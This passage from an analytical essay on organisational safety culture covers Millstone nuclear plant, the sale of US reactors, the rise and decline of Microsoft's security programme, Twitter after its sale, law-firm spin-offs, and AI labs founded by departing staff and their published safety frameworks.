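Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal of Yale blame the company's strategy. *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities* traces that strategy to the mid-1980s, when management set out to make the company a low-cost producer, an idea then fashionable among management consultants. Executives achieved many of their savings, but at a growing risk that the NRC would declare the plants unsafe. MacAvoy and Rosenthal argue that continuing was rational for the managers, though bad for the owners, because shareholders, customers and the public would bear most of the cost if the strategy failed. Their later book, *Corporate Profit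 and Nuclear Safety*, describes how executives' pay packages improved along with the company's earnings and share price, while the plants' failures became more severe.

The people who repaired the plant disagreed. Northeast hired Bruce Kenyon in September 1996 to run its nuclear operations. He told Nuclear Engineering International that cost-cutting had not been the main cause, because Millstone's resources were in line with the rest of the industry. He said the company had spent them inefficiently and its leaders were ineffective. Virginia Power, another utility, lent Marty Bowling to Northeast to lead the recovery of the second reactor. He also named ineffective leadership as the root cause.

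The NRC's investigators gave Kenyon and Bowling some support. They did not include a shortage of money among their seven root causes, which included reluctance to admit mistakes, poor communication and a management style that many staff found arrogant. But their task was to explain how the company and the NRC had handled employees' concerns, so they had little reason to study budgets. They also relied partly on employees' beliefs, even where they could not establish that these were entirely correct.

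There is also good evidence for blaming cost-cutting. Northeast's staff had complained of inadequate resources in 1991. When the NRC put Millstone on its list of troubled plants in January 1996, it cited a "historic emphasis on cost savings vs. performance", according to Time. Connecticut's advisory council blamed both the cost-cutting and the management style. Northeast's planned workforce cuts are often mentioned too, but they are weaker evidence. Time reported that the company planned to cut its nuclear workforce of 3,000 by a third over five years, but most of those cuts were still to come in 1996, so they cannot explain problems that were obvious in 1991.

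Kenyon's comparison does not settle the matter either. A plant can spend as much as its competitors and still put savings first whenever an employee finds a fault that is expensive to fix. Millstone may also have needed an above-average budget, because its three reactors came from different design families and could share fewer procedures and spare parts. The most plausible account, which combines the two views, is that the strategy gave managers a reason to discourage reports of problems, and they did. That would damage a plant's safety culture even if its budget looked normal.

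But MacAvoy and Rosenthal studied only one company, so they could not show that a low-cost strategy usually has this effect. Many other reactor owners faced similar pressure when states opened their electricity markets to competition.

Millstone's recovery began under the same owner. Kenyon asked other utilities for help, which no nuclear operator had done on this scale. Three utilities each took charge of one reactor's recovery. Virginia Power sent Bowling and eleven colleagues. Most of the second reactor's licensed operators got the chance to spend time at Virginia Power's plants, and people from one of those plants came to coach Millstone's staff. Checking that two of the reactors matched their approved designs took about 600 people two years and cost more than $500 million.

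In October 1996 the NRC also ordered Northeast to protect employees who raised concerns and to pay for an independent monitor. The monitor surveyed employees repeatedly, and by April 1998 the NRC's staff judged that the arrangements were working well enough for a restart. The third reactor restarted that July and the second in May 1999, while the company retired the first for economic reasons. The Stanford research on start-ups suggested that a leader who wants to restore an abandoned practice may have few people left who remember it. Northeast dealt with this problem by borrowing people from competitors that still had the habits it had lost, but only after its reactors were shut and the NRC had intervened.

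### When utilities sold their reactors

Dominion, a Virginia-based energy company, bought Millstone in April 2001. The Day's *Dominion's Matthews retires, leaving a legacy of powerful improvements at Millstone* (2010) reported that the plant was producing more electricity with two reactors than it had ten years earlier with three. That comparison overstates Dominion's contribution, because the first reactor had not run since 1995. Dominion's managers had also worked at Millstone during the restarts, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Millstone hits the grindstone*. Much of the improvement therefore came before the sale, when Dominion already had some influence at the plant.

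Separating the effect of a sale from other influences requires looking at many plants, including some that did not change hands. For the first four decades of US nuclear power, regulated utilities ran the reactors, and most owned only one or two. Then many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Davis and Wolfram report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that, from the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, which sell power at market prices. Some politicians feared that the buyers would neglect safety for profit.

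*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014), tested this fear with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sold plants averaged ten safety incidents a year before the sales and six afterwards, while plants that stayed with their utilities went from nine to seven over the same years. Incidents at the sold plants fell by four, but two of those probably reflect improvements across the whole industry, since incidents at the unsold plants also fell by two. The estimated effect of the sales is therefore a reduction of two incidents a year.

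The method works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That might not be true if utilities were especially eager to sell plants that had recently performed poorly. Millstone had serious problems from 1996 to 1998, recovered, and changed owners in 2001. A study that used the bad years as its baseline would attribute to the sale a recovery that was already under way.

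Hausman applied the method to several measures of safety and concluded that safety improved after the sales and that the plants generated more electricity. In a 2019 replication, Lei and Tsai found smaller effects, which disappeared in some periods. Their result weakens the case that new owners made reactors safer, but neither study suggests that the sales made safety worse overall.

Davis and Wolfram found that deregulation and the mergers that came with it were associated with a 10 per cent increase in reactors' operating performance. A reactor cannot achieve that if it keeps breaking down, so better maintenance could have raised both output and safety. Mergers may also have helped because a company with many reactors can move good managers and procedures between them, and by then the three largest companies controlled more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

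Benson (2019) notes in *Unbundling the Atom* that reactors around the world have become more reliable since the 1970s, and that the sales explain only part of this trend in the United States. Benson also found large, persistent differences between countries, with American reactors substantially outperforming those in other highly developed economies. Reliability is also an imperfect guide to safety, because an operator can keep a reactor running either by fixing faults early or by ignoring them.

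Evidence from other industries is consistent with Hausman's. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injuries at American workplaces became less frequent after private equity firms bought the companies that owned them. Private equity firms typically buy companies with borrowed money in order to resell them, so the result is surprising if one expects heavily indebted owners to save money on safety first. Li and colleagues found no significant change in culture after acquisitions but tracked only the buyers, and this study partly fills that gap by covering the acquired companies.

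But owners of this kind are likely to do well when judged on injuries. Injuries are common and soon cost the employer money in compensation and lost work, so an owner who plans to sell within a few years can expect to benefit from preventing them. The same owner might never see a return on a precaution against a disaster expected once in a thousand years. Hausman's results are more relevant to that sort of risk, though she also had to rely on events far more common than a meltdown.

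### Tenure, inspectors and the cost of a shutdown

A long tenure protects a leader's priorities, whatever they are, so the Navy's eight-year term does not by itself explain the contrast with Millstone. Ellis ran Northeast Utilities for about ten years, longer than any director of the naval programme since Rickover, which gave the company's low-cost strategy time to take hold.

The director of Naval Reactors serves a long term and, unlike the head of a listed company, has no share price to raise. He still has to keep ships ready for war and work within a budget. Safety also helps the Navy operate, because an accident in one harbour could close many others to its nuclear-powered ships. According to *History of Naval Reactors*, the programme considered its conservative engineering vital to public acceptance because these ships visit ports around the world.

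The NRC kept resident inspectors at Millstone, but its inspection reports in October 1990 and December 1995 described no problem with employees being afraid to speak up. The company's own assessments from the same periods described such a problem. The 1996 investigators concluded that NRC inspectors were generally not qualified to detect this fear, and that employees were unlikely to answer the agency's questions about it honestly. Connecticut's advisory council wanted the agency to rotate its resident inspectors more often.

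This failure mattered because the NRC oversaw 110 plants and could inspect only a fraction of what went on at them. It relied on employees to report the rest, so when Northeast punished employees for talking, it also deprived the regulator of information.

Naval Reactors stations its own representatives at its laboratories and shipyards. Krahn explains that the programme wants its engineers to be as capable as the contractors' best, so that they can judge technical proposals themselves instead of relying on the contractor's word. But the programme also sets and enforces its own safety standards. If its leaders became careless, there would be no equivalent of the NRC to order its reactors shut. The NRC was slow to use that power at Millstone, but it eventually did.

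In Hausman's study, the NRC oversaw both the reactors that were sold and those that were not, and it could still close a plant after a sale. Her results therefore cannot show how the new owners would have behaved without an outside regulator.

An independent producer earns nothing from a reactor that isn't running. In an earlier version of her paper, Hausman (2011) noted the argument that such companies would therefore work hard to avoid shutdowns. This may be why the feared decline in safety did not happen. But Northeast's shareholders also had plenty to lose, since the company lost almost all of its profit in 1996. The prospect of such a loss did not deter its managers, perhaps because, as MacAvoy and Rosenthal argue, little of it would fall on them. The threat of a shutdown seems more likely to work if the people who make the daily decisions also bear the losses from bad ones.

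The threat of lost income can also weaken over time. Hausman (2014) noted on a London School of Economics blog that America's reactors were ageing and that some might struggle to stay profitable. An owner who expects to close a plant soon has less future income to protect. The threat is also strongest for faults that stop a reactor by themselves. The valves that led Northeast to shut Millstone's third reactor had not stopped it from generating electricity, and a faulty part of that kind costs the owner nothing until an inspector finds it or an employee reports it.

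## Software: how Microsoft's security programme outlived and lost its founder's priority

Like the faulty valves at Millstone, a security flaw in software may not hurt its maker until someone finds it. But on 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft in 1975, emailed every full-time employee that if they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should "choose security". Twenty-two years later, a US government board concluded that the company had drifted away from that principle.

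### The memo and the release gate

Gates was chairman and chief software architect, and no longer chief executive, when he sent the memo, Fisher reported at the time in *Gates* (2002). Fast-spreading worms such as Code Red and Nimda had put the company under pressure, according to eWeek's *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy*. In December 2001 an employee, Michael Howard, spent two hours explaining security flaws to Gates and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had co-written. Gates had read it by the following Monday, Howard recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022).

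The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full, with a sceptical introduction. Gates argued that customers would not use Microsoft's new products unless they trusted them, so in 2002 he saw little conflict between security and sales. He also admitted that the company had previously attracted users by adding features. Security was therefore not a founder imprint in the strict sense, because Gates was trying to correct a habit he had helped establish, 27 years after starting the company. Managers who later put features first may have been returning to Microsoft's older norm.

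As a result of the memo, 7,000 programmers were to stop development for February 2002 to take security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, which cites the New York Times. Microsoft then turned what it had learned into a standard process, the Security Development Lifecycle, and made it compulsory for most of its products in 2004.

Steve Lipner and Howard described the process in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). At the start of a project, a central security team assigns an adviser to the product team. During design, engineers list the parts of the program an attacker could reach, work out how someone might attack each one, and choose defences. While writing the code, they avoid functions known to be risky, scan for common mistakes, and feed the program malformed data to see whether it breaks. When the product is nearly finished, the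 team reviews and tests it again.

The central team then does a final security review to judge whether the product is fit to ship. If the reviewers find flaws that earlier steps should have caught, they can send the product back to repeat those steps. After release, a response team handles reports of new flaws and passes on what it learns.

The gate gave people with no product to sell a say over the release date. But if they and the product team could not agree, senior executives decided, so the procedure still depended on the executives' priorities.

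The early results seem to have been good. Ten years after the memo, security experts inside and outside the company said Windows had become significantly harder to compromise, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*. ProPublica's *Whistleblower Says Microsoft Dismissed Warnings About a Security Flaw* (2024) reports that former employees described the memo as "transformational" at first. They said it made product divisions more responsive to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that assesses reported flaws, but that the centre's influence later waned.

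### The centre loses influence

Gates stopped working full-time at Microsoft in 2008. In 2014 Satya Nadella became chief executive and staked the company's future on Azure, a cloud computing business that was far behind Amazon's. That September, Microsoft broke up the Trustworthy Computing group, which had run the security programme since 2002. The company laid off some of the group's staff and divided the rest between its cloud and legal divisions, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014).

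Scott Charney, who led the group, said he had designed the change himself and denied that the company had become less committed to security. In Microsoft's *Looking forward* (2014), he argued that a process built for boxed software on a three-year schedule could not keep up with cloud services that changed constantly. His team kept company-wide responsibility for the lifecycle and for a separate programme covering the security of services in operation. One commentator told eWeek that security staff inside a business division would have more influence, because they could raise problems from the start instead of demanding changes later.

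This is a reasonable argument, but it assumes the division's managers want to hear about problems. Former members of the response centre told ProPublica that product managers had little reason to fix flaws quickly, because their pay depended on releasing new products and features. The problem was worst in Azure. Nate Warfield, who joined the centre in 2016, said people in Azure were promoted for launching new things, not for fixing security bugs. The centre was also short of staff. Dustin Childs, another former member, said colleagues learned to look for reasons not to fix a flaw, or to put it off until the next version, which could be years away.

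Andrew Harris, a Microsoft security specialist, encountered these habits after investigating a break-in in 2016. He found that an attacker who had broken into a customer's own servers could steal a key from a Microsoft login product and forge passes to the customer's cloud accounts, leaving almost no trace. The response centre declined to act because the attacker would first need access to those servers, so the flaw did not cross a "security boundary", a term with no formal definition at the time.

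Harris then asked the product team to tell customers to turn off a feature that spared them from logging in more than once. By his account, a manager objected that this would alert attackers, inconvenience the federal government and endanger Microsoft's chances of a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. Harris remembered the manager calling it "a business decision, not a technical one". He left in August 2020. Within months, the public learned that Russian hackers had used the weakness against several US agencies in the SolarWinds attack.

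The account of that conversation comes from Harris, who now works for a competitor, although three former colleagues remembered him complaining about the decision at the time. Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It said its assessment had gone through multiple reviews and matched the industry consensus. If so, staff followed the procedure, but customers still did not get the warning Harris wanted.

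### The stolen key and the Board's verdict

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that examined major incidents for the US government, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable.

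The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft used to mark login passes as genuine, which let them forge passes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand after a large cloud outage, and it had not finished building an automatic system. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it open government and business mailboxes too.

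Stopping the key replacements put keeping the service running ahead of security, and Gates's memo offered little guidance on that choice. He had ranked security above features, but he had also written that system outages should become a thing of the past. An engineer who stopped replacing keys to prevent another outage could have believed that trustworthy computing required it.

State Department staff, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using activity logs for which the department paid extra. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post giving a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. By November it had told the Board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

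The Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". It quoted Gates's memo and urged the company to restore the memo's principle at once. The Board did not trace Microsoft's decisions year by year from 2002, and one intrusion cannot show when a culture changed. The Board's comparison of Microsoft with other cloud companies is stronger evidence. After a hacking campaign in 2009 that targeted Google and more than two dozen other companies, the other major providers worked to protect their login systems against stolen keys. Google, for example, automated the replacement of keys where it could and began recording many of the passes it issued so that it could recognise forgeries. Microsoft faced the same threat but did less than these competitors, despite Gates's memo.

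Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

Written procedure seems to have preserved part of the norm. The lifecycle gave programmers training and tools that did not depend on Gates, and it survived the break-up of the group that ran it. But its steps mainly covered writing and releasing software, so a product could pass the final review and still depend on a seven-year-old key. The procedure also made the loss harder to see. In 2014 Charney could point to specialists and practices throughout the company as evidence that security was "in our DNA". These existed, but they did not determine who was promoted in Azure or whether anyone finished the automatic key system.

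### The attempt at repair

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after the intrusion but before the Board reported. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) ranked security above all other features and tied part of senior leaders' pay to progress on security. Nadella told employees to "Do security" when it conflicted with another priority, as Gates had. The pay change may matter more, since former employees had blamed incentives, but it covered only the senior leadership team.

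Microsoft soon fixed the weakness behind the intrusion. By the time of its first progress report, it was storing signing keys in dedicated hardware and replacing them automatically, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.

Progress on the whole plan is harder to judge. In April 2025 Microsoft said that five of its 28 objectives were nearly complete and that it had made significant progress on another 11, CIO Dive reported. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three objectives as having reached their target, three as near completion and 12 as making significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, the number with at least significant progress rose only from 16 to 18 in 15 months, although some of the 16 had advanced further.

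Some of Microsoft's figures are impressive. Phishing-resistant login checks covered about 92 per cent of employees' productivity accounts in April 2025. By July 2026 they covered 99.97 per cent of user and device combinations, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), though this is a slightly different measure. More than 99 per cent of full-time employees had completed compulsory training. Company leaders told Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, that the overhaul was producing results. However, Microsoft supplied all these figures and chose what to measure, and completing training is weak evidence of how someone will act when a deadline is close.

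Reporting from the summer of 2026 is less favourable to Microsoft. The ProPublica journalist Renee Dudley obtained a recording of a mid-May Microsoft meeting about flaws found by Mythos, Anthropic's AI model. In April alone, Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. By mid-May, Microsoft had yet to patch most of the hundreds of serious flaws that Mythos had found across the company's products. On 14 July it released more than 600 fixes, three times the previous record, set in June.

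These numbers are poor evidence about Microsoft's present culture. Much of the code is decades old, the tool is new, and other software makers face the same surge in reports. A company that searches harder will find more flaws. Staffing is better evidence, and Dudley reported that the response centre had been understaffed for years before the surge began. Microsoft would not discuss its staffing decisions but said it had invested heavily in people and in AI tools that sort the reports.

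Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* compared the initiative with 2002 and pointed out that Microsoft also didn't stop work on its main products this time. The Board had suggested that managers give new features lower priority until security had improved substantially. A pause would have been better evidence of commitment to security than a slogan, because it would have been costly.

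The initiative lost its first leader in 2026, when Nadella moved Charlie Bell, the security chief, to another post and replaced him with Hayete Gallot, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface*. By July eight senior security executives had reportedly left, according to NDTV's *Microsoft security boss Hayete Gallot reportedly leads executive reshuffle*. PYMNTS's *Microsoft's New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* relayed a report of several hundred layoffs in the same business. That business sells security products, so the cuts need not weaken Microsoft's own defences, but they will test whether the new habits depend on the people who introduced them.

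### Firms that copied the lifecycle

Microsoft published its lifecycle and gave away some of the tools, so other firms could adopt the procedure without hiring Microsoft's staff. Adobe and Cisco, which makes network equipment, built their own versions. Adobe stepped up its efforts in 2009, when attackers were regularly exploiting Reader, its program for PDF documents. It followed through at least in part by releasing a version of Reader in 2010 that confined a malicious document to a restricted area of the computer. The first publicly known attack to break out of that area came in 2013.

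Government purchasing gave firms another reason to follow secure development practices. After the SolarWinds attack, President Joe Biden ordered agencies to demand safer software, and in 2022 the White House budget office told them to obtain a statement from each supplier that it followed such practices. Suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. In January 2026 the office withdrew the requirement and let each agency decide whether to ask for a statement, so a firm that had adopted the practices only to win federal contracts now has less reason to keep them.

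In May 2024, 68 companies, including Microsoft, signed the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) voluntary Secure by Design pledge. They promised to work towards seven goals within a year, such as eliminating default passwords and making it easier for customers to gather evidence of an intrusion. By early 2025, more than 250 companies had signed.

As with the chemical industry's pledges, signing was easier to verify than compliance. Companies chose how to demonstrate progress and published their own accounts of it, and CISA could not penalise those that did nothing. The two officials who had led the campaign, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left the agency in April 2025, just before the first signatories' year ended. That January, the government had dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, the outsiders who had exposed Microsoft's decline.

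### Twitter after its sale

Microsoft's priorities shifted over years under managers who still professed the old ones, whereas Twitter's new owner changed its priorities openly and within weeks. Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October 2022, promising freer speech. He dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees in early November and dissolved its outside safety council in December.

Twitter was not founded on restricting abuse either. In 2012 one of its managers called it "the free speech wing of the free speech party", and it added most of its rules and moderation staff later. Musk could therefore present the change as a return to the company's origins.

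In *X under Musk's leadership*, a peer-reviewed study in PLOS ONE, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) measured hate speech on the platform before and after Musk bought it. They searched for English-language posts containing slurs and used software to filter out harmless uses. The weekly rate of hate speech was about 50 per cent higher after the purchase than in the months before it, and stayed high until at least May 2023. Likes on hateful posts doubled, which suggests more people saw them.

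But the rise began shortly before Musk took over, and the researchers said they could not attribute it to any particular policy. Users may have changed their behaviour because they expected looser rules. Unlike Hausman's work on reactor sales, the study also had no comparison with a similar network that kept its owner. Still, the increase lasted too long to be only a brief reaction to news of the sale. The data end in June 2023, the year the company ended the free access that academic researchers had used to collect posts.

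## When staff leave to found rival firms

Employees who think a company has its priorities wrong can leave and start a competitor. Several OpenAI employees did this in 2021 when they founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Other people who left OpenAI, Google or Meta have since started AI companies.

A spin-off can resemble its parent company in most ways and still differ from it on the points its founders cared about. Founders bring habits they no longer notice, such as how long to test and who has to approve a release. They have little time to develop new practices, so they will probably change the few that made them leave and copy the rest.

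### What spin-offs copied in Silicon Valley law firms

The sociologist Damon Phillips studied spin-offs among law firms, where most of what a firm owns is its lawyers' skills and contacts, and where annual directories record who worked where. His *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (2002) followed all 513 Silicon Valley partnerships with more than one lawyer between 1946 and 1996. He counted 137 of them as spin-offs, meaning that at least one founder had worked at another firm in the area within the previous three years.

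In their first six years, spin-offs were more likely to survive than firms whose founders were new to the area. Their yearly risk of failure was about 38 per cent lower, based on Phillips's coefficients. The spin-offs' founders brought clients, contacts and a ready-made way of dividing up work and pay. After six years, there was no clear difference in risk between the two groups.

The parent law firm's risk of failure rose about fourfold just after a spin-off, and was still about 2.5 times the normal level five years later and 1.5 times after ten. The risk rose most when the new firm practised in the same areas of law. Phillips checked whether lawyers were leaving firms that were already likely to fail, but firms that his model rated as likely to fail were not significantly more likely to produce spin-offs.

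Founders also seem to have taken bad routines with them. Spin-offs whose parent firm had recently failed were about twice as likely to fail, although a failing firm also has fewer clients for its lawyers to take. Founders who had been name partners at the old firm did worse if that firm was large, perhaps because they brought procedures too elaborate for a small firm.

Phillips's second study is more relevant to safety culture than evidence on firm survival, because it deals with a norm about how to treat people. Phillips (2005), *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, examined whether a law firm's record of promoting women predicted what its spin-offs would do. He used 421 firms founded after 1962, of which 134 were spin-offs. Founders from firms with a long history of women partners were more likely to make a woman partner. Founders from firms that had long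 employed women only as associates, the junior rank, were less likely to do so, even compared with founders from firms that had never employed a woman lawyer.

Phillips argues that founders copy routines without thinking about all their effects. A founder might adopt the old firm's demanding target for billable hours to help the new firm survive, without considering that it also hurts mothers' chances of promotion. Similarly, an AI founder who copies a release schedule also copies the time it leaves for testing.

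The old firm's history seems to have mattered more than the founder's personal experience. Founders were more likely to promote women if their old firm had had a woman partner for a larger share of its history, including years before the founder arrived. Founders who had spent more years working alongside women partners were not significantly more likely to promote women.

Former associates copied their old firm more closely than former partners did. Associates had usually worked at only one firm, while partners had seen alternatives and often left because they disagreed with how the firm was run. Craig Johnson, a partner at the area's leading firm, Wilson Sonsini, left to help found the Venture Law Group because he wanted to change how lawyers organised their work, won promotion and shared profits. But clients noticed no change in how the lawyers dealt with them.

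Phillips also tested for selection, because lawyers who favoured promoting women might have chosen firms that did so and then done the same in their own. He controlled for the old firm's share of women partners in the year each founder joined it. That share predicted promotions, so selection probably contributed, but the old firm's record still mattered.

Only 18 of the 134 spin-offs in this study ever had a woman partner, and Phillips fitted models with about 30 variables to those 18 events, which are too few for reliable estimates. Taken literally, one coefficient implies that a spin-off from a firm that had always had women partners was more than 7,000 times as likely to appoint one in a given year as a spin-off from a firm that never had. The direction of the effect may well be right, but its size is not believable. Phillips also did not observe any particular routine passing from one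 firm to another.

### The family tree of AI developers

OpenAI is partly a spin-off from Google. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it as a non-profit in 2015, partly because they feared that Google would control AI. Google had bought the British AI company DeepMind the year before. Ilya Sutskever left Google to lead OpenAI's research.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. Its first staff included researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. The company's Grok models now appear under the name SpaceXAI, as Grok 4.5 does in *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

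Anthropic came from an earlier split at OpenAI. Its founders included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela. The newsletter Obsolete describes the founders as a wave of departing safety staff, but some had also led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. They therefore left with knowledge of how to build such models as well as worries about them.

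A second group left OpenAI in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led a team working on how to control AI smarter than humans, resigned in May. Leike said that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and went to Anthropic. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which announced its only product would be a safe superintelligence. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left that autumn and started Thinking Machines early in 2025. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, joined her, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had spent about six months at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI.

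Staff from Google and Meta have also left to found rivals. Two former Google researchers co-founded Cohere, a Canadian developer, in 2019. Mistral, founded in France in 2023, has one founder from DeepMind and two from Meta. In a more recent example, Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) describes a plan that is partly a reaction against companies that use AI to oversee AI.

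These companies were at very different stages when they published a first safety framework, if they published one at all.

| Company | Founded | First safety framework | Its models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | September 2023 | Close behind OpenAI's |
| OpenAI | 2015 | December 2023 | At the frontier |
| Cohere | 2019 | February 2025 | Behind the frontier |
| xAI | 2023 | Draft in February 2025 | Near the frontier |
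| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Release policy in July 2026 | Behind the frontier |
| Mistral | 2023 | None in METR's comparison of late 2025 | Behind the frontier |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | None in METR's comparison of late 2025 | No model released |

Thinking Machines announced its first model in *Inkling* (2026) and explained its policy 16 days after publishing the model's weights. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), four outside organisations had examined Inkling before its release, and the company had fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. The main question was whether Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. This is a relative threshold, which compares a model with other developers' models instead of with a fixed level of danger.

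In November 2026 the company kept the weights of its next model private at launch until outside testers had finished. It gave something up by waiting, because releasing the weights would have made the model the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). But Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gave the following week as the intended release date. The company evidently expected the model to pass, and a week is a short delay. Its response to a failed test would reveal more about its priorities.

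### Inheritance or selection

Anthropic cannot have inherited its safety framework from OpenAI, because its founders left more than two years before either company had one. Anthropic published first and OpenAI followed three months later, so the idea spread between competitors, with METR's help.

Founders are more likely to have brought older habits with them from their former employers. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it was worried about misuse. Murati, Schulman and Weng all worked there at the time, and Thinking Machines now plans to widen access to its models in stages. Mistral's two founders from Meta had helped build Llama, a model whose weights Meta shared with researchers, and Mistral published the weights of its own first model. Neither case is conclusive, because staged release is now common and people who like open weights may have gone to Meta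 for that reason.

The case for selection is stronger at Anthropic. Phillips looked at what a law firm was like when each future founder joined it, and we can similarly look at what some of Anthropic's founders were working on before they joined OpenAI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written largely at Google, appeared in 2016, before Dario Amodei joined OpenAI. He and Chris Olah, who also went on to co-found Anthropic, were its first two authors. OpenAI cannot have been the original source of their concern about safety, although their years there may have changed what they thought a company should do about it.

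Like Johnson at the Venture Law Group, Anthropic's founders changed some things and kept others. They seem to have rejected how OpenAI handled risk but kept its basic strategy of training ever larger models. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an essay from the autumn of 2024, recalls that Anthropic repeatedly said at its founding that it did not want to contribute to an arms race. By the time of the essay, many people thought Anthropic had the strongest publicly available model, but the essay still judged its culture more sensitive to safety than OpenAI's.

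OpenAI's spin-offs differ from one another even though they share a parent. Phillips's results suggest two possible reasons. Most of the founders had been senior people, and in law firms senior people copied their old firm's practices less than juniors did. He also found that a parent's recent practices had more influence than its older ones, so people who left OpenAI in 2020 and in 2024 may have taken different habits with them. Musk founded xAI five years after leaving OpenAI, so under Phillips's three-year rule he would not count as a link between the two companies.

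Outside pressure, rather than inheritance or selection, explains part of the pattern. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Cohere and xAI published theirs that February, though neither was founded mainly over a safety dispute at a parent company, and Cohere's models were well behind the frontier. Mistral also promised a framework, but METR had none from it to compare in late 2025. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines did not yet exist at the time of the Seoul summit, and a company with no model to release also has less use for a release policy.

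Seven companies are too few to separate these explanations, and only four of them are OpenAI spin-offs, even on a generous definition. If exactly two of those four had been started by people who left OpenAI over safety, and only those two had published frameworks, that match would still occur by chance one time in six. The actual match is weaker, because Safe Superintelligence was founded for the sake of safety but had published no framework by late 2025. The companies are also not independent cases, since Schulman alone worked at three of them between August 2024 and February 2025.

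Anthropic's founders showed that people who leave over safety can build a leading competitor and commit it to a written framework before their old employer has one. The sample cannot show how often this happens, or whether such a company will keep its commitments when they become expensive.

### What the parent loses

OpenAI has not suffered the fate of Phillips's law firms. No firm in his sample had more than 500 lawyers, and he warned that the danger to parent firms might be limited to small and medium-sized organisations. A large company can replace researchers and keep its customers, but it may find it harder to replace the people who were willing to object.

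After Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded their team. In July 2024 it moved Aleksander Mądry, who ran its work on catastrophic risks, to another job. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety role with any power. Another said it was never clear, even from inside, what the company had promised about safety or who was working on it. This resembles what one would expect from Baron and colleagues' turnover figures, because as staff leave, fewer people remember why a rule exists. However, both accounts are anonymous and come from people who had left.

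A spin-off also gives later dissenters somewhere to go. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that several more OpenAI employees had moved to Anthropic by July 2026. If leaving is easy, fewer people may stay and argue. But managers who fear losing good researchers have a reason to listen to them, an advantage the engineers at Millstone could not count on.

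Interconnects questioned whether founding new companies was the best way to make AI safer. It argued that improving a system millions of people use might do more good than building a perfectly safe one nobody uses, and that each new company needs so much capital that investors will push it to behave like the others. It also doubted that Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence could thrive independently. Anthropic has since become one of the leading developers, and its models are widely used, but the concern about investors still stands. OpenAI also has another strong competitor to keep up with.

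It is also unclear how much the departures changed OpenAI's own habits. Safety staff were still leaving in 2026. One was David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 launches and blamed the company's culture, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Yet a few days before his criticism appeared, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Nuclear operators and airlines already use such documents. The people who remained, or who replaced those who left, were still at least proposing new safety rules.

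## Biotechnology: norms among firms that share no founders

Many later biotechnology firms have no tie to the field's pioneers, unlike Anthropic, whose founders had worked at OpenAI. These firms learn the technique from a licence, a published paper or a supplier. Some also receive a rule, such as a test that every batch has to pass. The reason for the rule is harder to convey, but staff need to know it when something unforeseen happens.

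In biotechnology, university researchers often worked out a technique and its precautions before companies adopted it. What reached those companies varied widely between 1955 and 2026.

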